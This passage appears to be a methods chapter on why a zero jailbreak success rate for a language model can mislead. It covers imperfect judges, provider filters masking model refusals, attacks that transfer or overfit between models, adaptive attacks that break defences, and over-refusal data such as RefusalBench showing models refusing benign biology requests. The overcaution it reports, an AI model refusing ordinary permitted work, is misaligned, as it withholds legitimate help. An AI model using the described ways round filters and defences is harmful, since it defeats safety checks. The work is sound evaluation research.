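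Judges often make the same mistakes, which makes a vote among several of them less reliable. Schwinn and colleagues found that one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on replies that all the other judges had misjudged.

Testers can measure a judge's sensitivity by planting replies they know to be successes, a form of positive control. Gao did this with the two human annotators; one recognised all 12 harmful examples and the other recognised 11. If a judge finds 12 of 12, its sensitivity is at least 78% with 95% confidence. Both this figure and the result of 0 of 300 are uncertain, so combining them means allowing for error in each. With a 2.5% chance of error for each, the sensitivity is at least 74% and the measured rate is at most 1.2%, so the true rate is at most 1.7%.

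The planted replies should be as hard to recognise as real successes. Blatant examples would make the judge look more sensitive than it is, so the set should include partial answers and answers that begin with an apology. All the planted replies should also resemble the target's own writing. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target, but a target with no recorded successful attacks has no known harmful replies to test the judge on.

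With an open model, testers can switch off its refusals and collect harmful replies in its usual style. Wan and colleagues produced such replies for both Llama models but did not label them by hand. With a closed model, testers may have to use harmful replies from an earlier version or a similar model, and assume that the judge recognises the tested model's harmful replies equally well. If they have no good estimate of the judge's sensitivity, they can publish the bound for several values. For 0 successes in 300, the bound is 1% if the judge detects every success, 2% if it detects half, and 10% if it detects a tenth.

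## Did the model refuse, or did a filter around it?

A judge can be right that 300 attempts produced nothing harmful even if none of the requests reached the model. Companies that sell access to closed models run other checks around them, and any of these can stop an attack. Testers usually use such a model through an API, an interface for sending requests from one program to another, so they must work out what stopped each attempt from the response alone.

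### Where a request can stop

A provider may block the whole account. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI sorts GPT-5 requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If it continues, usually for more than seven days, it loses access. For suspicious cybersecurity traffic, OpenAI may also temporarily suspend access to certain models, and the API then returns the error code "cyber_policy". The suspension can cover a whole organisation if it has not given each user a separate identifier.

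Safety testers send the kind of traffic that these checks look for. Suppose a script sends 300 attacks and the provider suspends the account after the fortieth. If the script counts errors as failed attacks, it reports 0 successes in 300 attacks, with an upper bound of 1.0% on the success rate. Only 40 attacks ran, so the bound should be 7.2%.

An API-level filter may check the prompt before it reaches the model. Such filters are often trained models too, like Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, when Google's filter rejects a prompt, the reply contains a code for the reason, such as "PROHIBITED_CONTENT". Other replies are less clear. In August 2025, a user of OpenAI's forum posted an error under the title *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?* The error's type was "invalid_request_error", and only the accompanying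 message mentioned the usage policy.

If the prompt reaches the model, the model may refuse in its own words. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists this as a standard text response, which software cannot tell from any other answer without reading it. But Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* says the model's own refusals and classifier blocks both arrive with "refusal" as the stop reason, the code for why the text ended. The guide tells developers to check the policy category to see which classifier acted. The category can be blank, in which case a tester should record the cause as unknown.

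A filter can also stop an answer while the model is writing it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* names six Claude models whose classifiers can decline a request before or during the answer. The reply is empty if the classifier acts before the answer starts, and may break off in the middle if it acts later. Anthropic tells developers to discard the unfinished text, but safety testers should have the judge read it first, because an attacker who watches the answer appear word by word has already received that part. Google's filter deletes the whole answer, so the tester's program gets the value "None" instead of text.

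The provider may also hand the request to another model. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI reroutes suspicious requests in its coding tool Codex from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. The model-name field in the response log shows the switch. Anthropic offers a similar fallback, but developers have to turn it on. If Claude Fable 5's classifiers decline a request, Claude Opus 4.8 can answer it. Later messages in that conversation may then go straight to Opus 4.8 for about an hour, so the later turns of an attack on Fable 5 may be testing Opus 4.8 instead. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, a ranking of models by capability, discloses the fallback by labelling one entry "Claude Fable 5 (with fallback)".

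| What stops or diverts the request | What the tester may receive | How a script may get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Errors, even for harmless requests | Counts every remaining attack as a refusal |
| Input filter | An error, or an empty reply with a code | Counts the block as the model's own refusal |
| The model | A refusal in ordinary text | Misses an unusually worded refusal |
| Output filter | An empty or unfinished reply | Throws away harmful text that had already arrived |
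| Rerouting | A normal answer from another model | Credits the answer to the model under test |

### How test software records a block

If a filter blocks an attack and returns an empty reply, a search for refusal phrases finds none and wrongly counts the attack as a success. A language-model judge would probably find nothing harmful in the empty reply and count the attack as a failure. Two studies of the same filtered model could therefore report attack success rates of 100% and 0%.

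Error monitoring does not catch these blocks, because Anthropic's API returns a classifier refusal as a successful response. In a batch, a refused request has the status "succeeded", which refers to the delivery of the response, not to the success of the attack.

Inspect, the test software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), records a classifier block as "content_filter". According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect then normally scores the task anyway, usually as a zero that looks the same as a genuine failure. This makes a capable model look incapable in a test of hacking skill, and in a test of attacks it gives the model credit for attacks that the filter stopped.

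Testers can instead set Inspect to raise an error after a block. The first error then ends the whole evaluation unless they also set the program to continue, and they still have to decide whether to include blocked attempts in the denominator. "One attempt per goal" can also mean up to four requests, because one of Inspect's standard agents retries three times after a block by default, while another does not retry.

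The judge may also have a filter around it. A language-model judge has to read the target's reply, and a filter is most likely to block replies that contain real harm. If the script records a missing verdict as "safe", the most harmful successful attacks are the most likely to be counted as failures. Inspect has settings that let testers handle refusals by the judge separately from refusals by the target.

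Suppose a filter blocks 240 of 300 attacks and the model refuses the other 60. The upper bound on the attack success rate is 1.0% for the model and filter together. For the model alone it is 4.9%, and that bound applies only to attacks like the 60 that passed the filter. Those were probably milder than the rest, since the filter didn't block them. If the filter had blocked all 300, the test would give no upper bound for the model alone.

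### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

This distinction clearly matters in the Safety Index, which Artificial Analysis introduced on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The company tests proprietary models through their makers' APIs, with whatever filters the makers run. It tests open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download, on local computers without safety classifiers.

The index combines five evaluations. Four come from the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The company developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques. The launch chart shows 26 of 56 models.

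*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 expert-written adversarial prompts on threats to national security and public safety, each with its own scoring questions. Scale Labs, which runs the FORTRESS leaderboard, pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one and uses a panel of language models as judges.

The Safety Index covers only harms that nearly everybody condemns, such as offensive hacking, child abuse and help with weapons of mass destruction. Industry partners chose these as the harms of most concern. Artificial Analysis left out bias and manipulation because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because much depends on context. The score is a weighted average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Compliance is included to avoid rewarding blanket refusal.

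An invented example shows how the difference in setup can affect the ranking. Two identical models each refuse 80% of harmful requests and answer 95% of harmless ones. One company publishes its model's weights. The other sells access through an API with a filter that blocks 90% of the harmful requests the model would have answered and 3% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
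|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, run locally | 80% | 95% |
| Same model behind a filter | 98% | 92% |

If two models had the same training but only one had a filter, the filtered model would rank higher. A clumsier filter could lower its rank by blocking many harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless cybersecurity work can trigger its classifiers.

Artificial Analysis says the setup simulates how a motivated person could use each model. This is sensible because such a person can download an open model and run it without a filter, but cannot remove the filter from a closed one. The ranking therefore measures how hard it is to get harmful help from each model as its maker released it. It does not show which developer trained its model to refuse most reliably. For that, the launch article's separate treatment of refusals by the API and refusals by the model is more useful than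 the overall score. The open-weight models, which the article charts separately, can be compared with one another more directly because none of them had a filter.

Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, avoided the mixture in its first safety ranking of agents, published two days later. According to 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena tested 15 open-weight models and plans to test closed ones later. Each model faced 735 harmful requests, five times each, in a sandbox without internet access. The models complied in about 15% of runs, ranging from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. In 29.5% of cases, the model eventually refused but had already taken an action. A filter that checks only an agent's final text would also come too late in those cases.

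When Arena adds closed models, it will have to either test them with their filters or leave out those whose filters it cannot remove.

### Should testers measure the model or the whole system?

The whole system is the right thing to measure for anyone who faces the deployed product. A fraudster with an ordinary account has to get past the account checks, the filters and the model, and the intended victim is equally safe whichever of them stops the fraud. A test of the model alone would count attacks that no customer could carry out. It would also give developers less reason to build good filters, because they would get no credit for them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* measures the whole system, and puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at less than $300 each.

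One reason to measure the model separately is that the filter may not always be there. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* describes refusal training and classifier monitors as separate measures, and offers some security researchers more permissive models. A zero measured on an ordinary account does not show what happens when these researchers use the model, when a criminal takes over one of their accounts, or when somebody steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere.

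Companies also change their filters. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, which covers the rerouting in Codex, says the company was still adjusting its classifiers and planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on single requests. The new checks would affect only suspicious requests, instead of every request from a flagged account. A zero attack success rate measured before such a change may not hold afterwards, even with the same model.

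Testing the model without its filter matters most for claims about training. If a company says that a new training method made its model refuse every attack, results from behind a filter cannot support the claim, because a model without that training might also have scored zero behind the same filter. A customer deciding whether the product is safe to offer to the public can still use those results if the customer's own service has the same filter.

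### Why a filter can stop every known attack

Many published jailbreaks wrap each harmful request in the same long text. A filter can learn to recognise that text and block the attack whatever the request is, which gives a success rate of exactly zero. A model's own refusals tend to vary with the request and from run to run, so a large test will often find a few attacks that succeed.

If a filter blocked the attempts, their number is very weak evidence. If 300 attempts all use one wrapping, they amount to a single observation of whether the filter recognises that wrapping. Even if the filter blocks ten different methods, the upper bound on the share of similar methods that would get through is 26%. That figure assumes that the ten are a random sample of the methods an attacker might use. Published methods are not a random sample, because the provider may have used them to train the filter.

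A provider can thus use a filter to reduce a published attack's success rate to zero without changing the model. Google Cloud describes its filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour. If a new attack gets past the filter, the result depends on whether the model itself refuses. The test did not measure this, so the model may refuse nearly everything or almost nothing.

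Google does not update its configurable filter for model versions it has already released, so a later test of the same version should run against the same filter. If a provider makes no such promise, the filter may change between tests, so testers who repeat an old attack should give the date of each run.

### Telling the layers apart

The easiest way to tell a model's refusal from a filter's block is to log more than the text of the reply. A useful log includes the stop reason, any error code, the policy category, the name of the model that answered and any unfinished text. Test software can also record the causes separately, as Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, does with different codes for a content filter, a guardrail and a classifier refusal. The tester can then report how many attacks the filter blocked, how many the model refused and how many ended in an error.

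Testers can detect an account block by sending a few harmless requests at regular intervals. If the model answers them at first but the API later returns errors, the attacks sent in between may never have reached the model.

Logs show what stopped each attack but not what the model would have done without the filter. One way to find out is to send the same attacks to the same model through another access route, such as a cloud company's service or, for an open model, a local copy. *RefusalBench*, by Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic, traces a large difference in refusals to the access route. But the other route may have the same filter. AWS shows a Claude Fable 5 request on Amazon's cloud ending in the same kind of classifier refusal, with an empty reply. Two routes can also differ in their standing instructions or in the exact version of the model, so a difference in results is not always due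 to a filter.

Some filters can be turned off. Google lists its adjustable filters as off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but a code sample on the same page marks a medium threshold as the default. Testers should choose the setting themselves and report it. The restricted BLOCK_NONE setting is especially useful because it stops the blocking but still returns the filter's scores, so a single run gives testers both what the model wrote and the filter's scores for how harmful it was.

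Even then, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, nobody can disable the built-in protections against severe harms, including cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Many attack tests cover these harms.

Outside testers need the provider's agreement to remove such protections. Providers already make special arrangements with some testers. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that Anthropic gave the UK AISI access to an early snapshot of a model. A provider could also share a "helpful-only" version, one not trained to refuse. This version is useful for testing a filter by itself, though it cannot show how well the released model refuses. A tester who has both versions and can switch the filter on and off can run the same 100 attacks on all four combinations. The figures here are invented.

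| Successful attacks | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 0 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Helpful-only version | 3 of 100 | 96 of 100 |

The filter alone stops nearly all the attacks, and the model alone stops them less reliably. If the two fail independently, about 0.4% of such attacks would get past both, and a test of 100 would show no successes 69% of the time. If every attack that gets past the filter also works on the model, 3% would get past both, and a test of 100 would show no successes only 5% of the time. The zero in the table therefore suggests that the model stops some of the attacks the filter misses. An attacker who can develop attacks against both layers at once may still find one that gets past both.

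## Were the attacks developed on a different model?

A model may receive every request and refuse them all because the attackers developed their attacks on a different model. They usually try many versions of an attack on this source model and keep the ones that work, so the attacks they keep are suited to its weaknesses. A target with different weaknesses may refuse all of them, even if the same search on the target would have found attacks that work.

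### How a search for attacks overfits

When an attack is the best of many candidates, some of its lead over the others usually comes from luck. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had succeeded in their competition, many failed against the same model. For Claude and GPT models, the repeat success rate was 50% or more. Another part of the lead comes from quirks of the source model. Only the part that comes from weaknesses shared by both models carries over to the target, so a search that mostly exploits luck and quirks has overfitted.

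A simple formula shows how much of the gain to expect on the target:

expected success on the target = target average + correlation × scaled gain on the source

The target average is the mean success rate of all the candidates on the target. The gain is the chosen attack's success rate on the source minus the candidates' average there. It is scaled by dividing it by the standard deviation of the candidates' success rates on the source and multiplying by their standard deviation on the target. The correlation is 1 if the candidates' rates on the two models rise and fall exactly together, and 0 if they are unrelated. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship, so it is only a rough guide when rates are close to zero.

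Suppose the candidates' average success rate on the source model is 10%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The search keeps one that succeeds 40% of the time, three standard deviations above average. On the target, the candidates average 2% with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the scaled gain is three times 2, or 6 points.

| Correlation | Expected success on the target | Chance of no success on 50 goals at that rate |
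|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 8% |
| 0 | 2% | 36% |

If an attack's score on the model it was developed on is uncorrelated with its score on the target, the chosen attack does no better on the target than a candidate picked at random. A search on the target could find an attack that scores three standard deviations above the average candidate there and succeeds 8% of the time. Testing with only the transferred attack would understate that risk by a factor of four.

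The correlation depends partly on how similar the two models are. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on each of 20 open-weight models. They measured similarity by checking how often two models represented the same harmless prompts as close neighbours. The more similar the models, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs also shared many weaknesses. Training a model to imitate a target's harmless answers made attacks developed on that model work better on the target, which suggests that similarity helps to cause transfer.

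Searching for longer can make an attack less effective on other models. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used an automated search to find text that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. In one search, success on other models rose during the first half and then began to fall, which they read as a possible sign of overfitting. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a similar pattern when attacks are reused on other requests rather than other models. Less thoroughly optimised attacks worked on other requests 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for those that fitted their original request better.

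### How each model can look safer on the other's attacks

Suppose testers put equal effort into developing 100 attacks on Model A and 100 on Model B, then run all 200 on both models. The results in this example are hypothetical.

| Attacks developed on | Successes on A | Successes on B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Model B | 0 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

A tester with only the attacks developed on A would report 40% for A and zero for B, with an upper bound of 3.0%. A tester with only the attacks developed on B would report the opposite. Both bounds are correct for the attacks used, but neither shows which model is easier to break. Attacks developed on A succeed against A as often as attacks developed on B succeed against B. Pooling the attacks helps only if the sources are balanced. If 180 of 200 attacks were developed on A and 20 on B, the pooled rates would be 36% for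 A and 4% for B.

Dziemian and colleagues published a table showing how often attacks that had broken each of 13 source models succeeded on 15 target models. Attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded at least half the time when rerun on it, and between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Opus 4.5 therefore looks fully resistant when tested with the Qwen attacks, but roughly as vulnerable as the other models when tested with the attacks that had broken it.

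Neither set is a fair test by itself. The Qwen attacks came from a search on a weaker model, and the other 44 were included because they had already worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks from more robust source models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4) give better evidence. They succeeded more than 10% of the time on every other target but only 1% to 5% of the time on Opus 4.5. This result and the low success rate of people's direct attacks on Opus 4.5 suggest that the model was harder to break, though not impossible.

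Other studies also find that attacks carry over more easily from robust models to weak ones than the reverse. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports that when an injection hijacked GPT-5 on a task, other models were also hijacked on that task 82.5% of the time on average. Many injections that worked on weaker models failed on the strongest. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same asymmetry between Llama 3.2 and the less aligned Qwen.

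Part of this asymmetry is arithmetic. Suppose 50 attacks work on a weak model, and five of those, but no others, work on a strong model. Every attack that works on the strong model also works on the weak one, but only 10% of the attacks that work on the weak model also work on the strong one. If a tester picks ten of the 50 at random and runs them on the strong model, there is a 31% chance that all ten will fail. The tester would then report a zero success rate even though five of the 50 attacks work on that model.

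Readers therefore need to know which model the attacks were developed on before interpreting a zero. This includes the zero reported for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in August 2026, which involved attacks developed on Claude Opus 4.7.

### Public attacks that developers have already patched

Public attacks can make a model look even safer, because a developer can train both the model and a filter to recognise their wording. For this reason, Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work less well, so they mostly wrote new prompts based on the published methods.

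Patching can push the measured rate below the rate for new attacks of the same kind. The most successful attacks tend to spread furthest, so developers are most likely to patch them. This can make the correlation in the formula negative. With a correlation of −1/3, the expected success rate in the earlier example is 2% − 2% = 0%. An attacker who writes a new attack would still succeed 2% of the time on average, and more often after searching for one that works.

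Comparisons are less reliable when developers have patched different attacks. Dziemian and colleagues gave each company the attacks on its own models. If one company trains on them and another does not, a later test with the same attacks will favour the first company, even if both models are equally vulnerable to new ones. Outsiders often cannot tell whether this has happened. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) largely avoids drawing conclusions about closed models because their developers might have patched them without saying so.

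Testers can check for a narrow patch by comparing old attacks with newly written ones that use the same methods. If only the new attacks work, the zero success rate on the old ones reflects a narrow patch. If both fail, a narrow patch is a less likely explanation.

### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

Researchers studying image classifiers, programs that label pictures, had already learned to distrust attacks borrowed from another model. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. Attackers often find these changes by following the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error.

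Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their defences worked even against attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the defences made the gradient missing, random or otherwise unusable. Standard attacks rely on the gradient, so they failed even though pictures that fooled the classifier still existed. Attacks adapted to these defences broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The classifier's accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven.

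Adapting the attacks did not break every defence. One of the other two defences, which trained the classifier on attacks generated during training, kept an accuracy of 47%, and the new attacks did not contradict its original claims.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack failed because of its own flaws. For example, an attacker who can change a picture without limit should always succeed, so a success rate below 100% means the attack needs work. An attacker with full access to the model should also do at least as well as one without full access.

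*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a general reason for such failures. Researchers had adjusted existing attacks to existing defences, so those attacks could easily fail on a new one. Adaptive attacks can also miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have been enough for all 13.

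The question of whether attacks transfer between models came up again with language models. Zou and colleagues developed attacks on Vicuna and Guanaco, two small open models from 2023, and tried them on closed models using 388 harmful requests.

| Attacks developed on | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
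| Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% |

The zero for Claude 2 puts an upper bound of 0.8% on that attack's success rate for similar requests. Adding Guanaco to the source models raised the rate from zero to 1.8% for Claude 2 and from 2.6% to 37.6% for Claude 1, with no change to either target. The results come from only a few attacks, so some of the difference could be luck. Zou and colleagues suggest the attacks worked better on GPT models because Vicuna's training data included ChatGPT answers, which would fit the later finding about similar models.

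Meade and colleagues then showed that this transfer was unreliable. They developed attacks with the same search method and tried them on 13 open models. On three, including Llama-2-7B-Chat, the transferred attacks did not raise the average success rate. Attacks did not even transfer reliably between the two sizes of Llama 2.

Developing an attack on the target model does not guarantee success either. Zou and colleagues reached a success rate of 84% on new requests with an attack developed on Llama-2-7B-Chat. But when Meade and colleagues developed three attacks on the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, they raised the attack success rate by an average of only four percentage points. The two studies used different judges and models, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but they show that one failed search can be a weak test even when it is run on the model being tested.

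### Near-zero defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 language-model defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences had published attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and adapted it, using a large computing budget.

Against two defences that use extra instructions to keep the model on the user's task, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adaptive attacks more than 95%. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate was 2% for fixed attacks and 96% for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded less often against PIGuard, a detector of injected instructions, but the rate was still 71%. Against MELON, which runs the model twice to look for signs of an injection, they succeeded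 76% of the time, or 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked.

More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a competition. In a selected set of scenarios, the fixed attack never succeeded, the automated adaptive attack succeeded 69% of the time, and at least one person succeeded in every scenario. That last result combines the attempts of a large group, so a single attacker would probably succeed in fewer scenarios.

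These results do not show how often a near-zero success rate on fixed attacks would be misleading for AI models in general. Nasr and colleagues studied specific defences, many from research papers, and gave some attackers information an outsider might lack, such as a detector's confidence score. They also tested different defences on different benchmarks, and warn that the resulting rates cannot be used to rank the defences.

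### Attacks that work on other models unchanged

Attacks developed on one model often work on another, sometimes every time. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model blocked every plain request for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but that a public jailbreak made for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged 100% of the time. Using the jailbreak took about 15 minutes of effort.

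The test shows that developers do not always patch public attacks, even those aimed at their own models. It also shows that the zero success rate on plain requests revealed little about the model's safety. But a model and its predecessor are likely to share weaknesses, which makes it easier for attacks to transfer between them. The result is weaker evidence about whether attacks transfer between different companies' models.

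Other evidence covers less closely related models. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical prompt injections that worked on nine models in 21 of the study's 41 scenarios. Participants may have copied one another's ideas, which would make transfer look easier than it is for attackers working alone. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) trained an automated attacker on Mistral-7B or Llama-3-70B and ran it on the other model without retraining. The attacker beat an existing method in every case. It carried over a learned way of choosing attacks, which may transfer to a new model better than a fixed prompt does.

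A successful attack proves that the target has a weakness, whichever model the attack was developed on. Kaur's reasoning about failed campaigns implies that a failure is stronger evidence of robustness when the attack carries over to more of the vulnerable models. If an attack works on 80% of vulnerable models and no robust ones, a failure lowers the odds that the target is vulnerable by 80%. If it works on only 10% of vulnerable models, the odds fall by only 10%. A zero success rate can therefore be fairly informative when the attacks come from a similar, unpatched model, but it may add almost nothing when they come from an unrelated one.

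### Giving every target the same adaptive effort

To fix this, testers would develop new attacks on each target with the same effort, using equally skilled attackers and the same access, budget and stopping rule. They would also need to adjust automated tools to each target, because settings chosen on one model can test that model harder than the others.

The attacks would then differ between targets, but the comparison would be fairer. Chouldechova and colleagues require compared rates to measure the same quantity, so testers should not compare one model's rate under transfer attacks with another's under direct attacks, which are developed on the target itself. If testers develop direct attacks on both models, both rates measure how often an attacker with a given budget succeeds.

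When testers develop attacks separately for each model, they can no longer say that the same prompt worked on one model and failed on the other. They also can't attribute a difference in success rates to the models alone, because the rates depend on how well the search for attacks went on each model. They can still use the same goals for both models, and can run all the finished attacks on both as a separate transfer test.

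Equal effort is hard to get from human attackers. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes a test in which 127 paid workers attacked GPT-5-Mini and a version of it with extra training on which instructions to prioritize. The workers also competed for bounties, usually $510 for each combination of model and type of task.

| | GPT-5-Mini | Version with extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 271 | 265 |
| Average attempts per task | 33 | 52 |
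| Tasks with a successful attack | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Success rate per attempt | 1.5% | 0.4% |

The workers made more attempts per task on the retrained model, which was the harder target, probably because people tend to stop once they succeed. This imbalance strengthens the conclusion, since the retrained model had the lower attack success rate despite facing more attempts. If it had faced fewer, a lack of effort could have explained its result.

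The cost also limits the number of searches. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks out of their leaderboard partly because such attacks are often more complex and expensive. A tester who can afford only ten independent searches per model cannot get an upper bound on the success rate below 26%. If none of the ten succeeds on one model, at least five must succeed on another for the difference to be significant (p = 0.033).

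Testers might save money by adapting attacks only to some models, but scores on a weak first test are a poor way to choose which ones. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) studied 42 image encoders, which turn pictures into numbers for other programs. When the attack became much more thorough, the scores of 17 encoders fell by at least 20 percentage points. If testers could examine only 11 encoders in depth, choosing those with the lowest scores on the weak test would find five of the 17, while choosing those that drifted most under the weak attack would find 11.

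For language models, the nearest equivalent may be to look for partial answers and hesitant refusals as well as successes. These studies don't show that this works equally well for jailbreaks, and a model that flatly refuses everything would give no such clues. To rank that model against others, a tester would still have to attack it directly, with the same budget used for the others.

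## Could the model score zero by refusing everything or by being unable to comply?

A model that refuses everything scores zero on any test made up only of harmful requests, and so does a model that lacks the skill to do what the attacker wants. The attacker gets nothing in either case, but the score does not show that the model can recognise harm and withstand pressure. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave more cautiously than in ordinary use.

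### Refusing harmless requests too

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* measures blanket refusal using harmful and harmless requests on matching themes. The researchers sent 100 of each to four small open models. They replaced letters with lookalike characters and used a template around each request to tell the models about the encoding. The harm gap is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones.

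| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
| Tülu-3-8B | 93% | 48% | 45 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 30% | 61 points |
| Mistral-7B | 91% | 63% | 28 points |

A test with only harmful requests would rank Llama first, although Llama no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. In plain text, it had refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. Most of the change came from the template, since Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests when the researchers put the template around ordinary, readable text.

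Testing only harmful requests can also hide an improvement. Between the first and last stages of Tülu's safety training, its refusal rate for encoded harmful requests did not change significantly (99% to 94%), but its refusal rate for encoded harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%.

A filter can produce a zero in a similar way. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates prompt injections, the detector PIGuard cut the success rate of a fixed attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.0%. When there was no attack, it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. An adaptive attack still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

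### RefusalBench: 19 models on the same biology prompts

In RefusalBench (May 2026), Weidener, Brkic and colleagues sent 141 requests about protein design to 19 models, five times each, without jailbreaks. The requests form 47 sets of three, each applying the same task to different proteins. The benign version uses a human protein, the borderline version uses one from a serious pathogen, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. Language models judged the replies. The strict refusal rate, which counts open refusals and replies that dodge the task, ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

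Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 control requests that models should refuse. Each openly asks for help making something more harmful and gives no legitimate purpose. The eight models shown in the table each refused at least 95% of the 75 runs. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one run.

| Model | Should-refuse controls refused | Dual-use refused | Benign refused |
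|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 81.7% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96% | 17.0% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 87.7% | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 76.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 95.3% | 91.5% |

Seven models answered none of the should-refuse controls, but this is weaker evidence that a model recognises danger if it also refuses most other prompts. If Kimi refused 91.5% of all biology prompts regardless of content, and gave the same result in all five runs of each prompt, it would have a 26% chance of refusing all 15 controls without recognising any danger. The same chance is close to zero for Grok, which refused 3% of benign prompts. The live RefusalBench table has since added Claude Opus 4.8 as a ninth reliable refuser. It refused 57% of benign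 prompts, though two of its three judges were new.

A perfect score can hide an increase in refusals of harmless requests. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both refused every dual-use prompt, but the benign refusal rate rose from 33% in 4.6 to 77% in 4.7. Weidener and colleagues subtract the benign refusal rate from the dual-use refusal rate to calculate Youden's J, which fell from 0.67 to 0.23. Grok had the highest J, at 0.79. But J counts refusing a harmless request as equally bad as answering a dangerous one, so anyone who fears a pandemic more than delayed research could reasonably prefer Opus 4.7 to Grok. The dual-use prompts also have plausible research purposes, so experts would have to decide which of them a model should refuse.

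A yes-or-no score also does not record partial help. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of dual-use prompts and partly answered another 64%. Weidener and colleagues did not assess how useful the partial answers would be to an attacker.

Models also differed widely on another biology benchmark, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that 52 models refused anywhere from under 10% to almost 100% of dangerous queries.

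### Did the refusals come from the access route?

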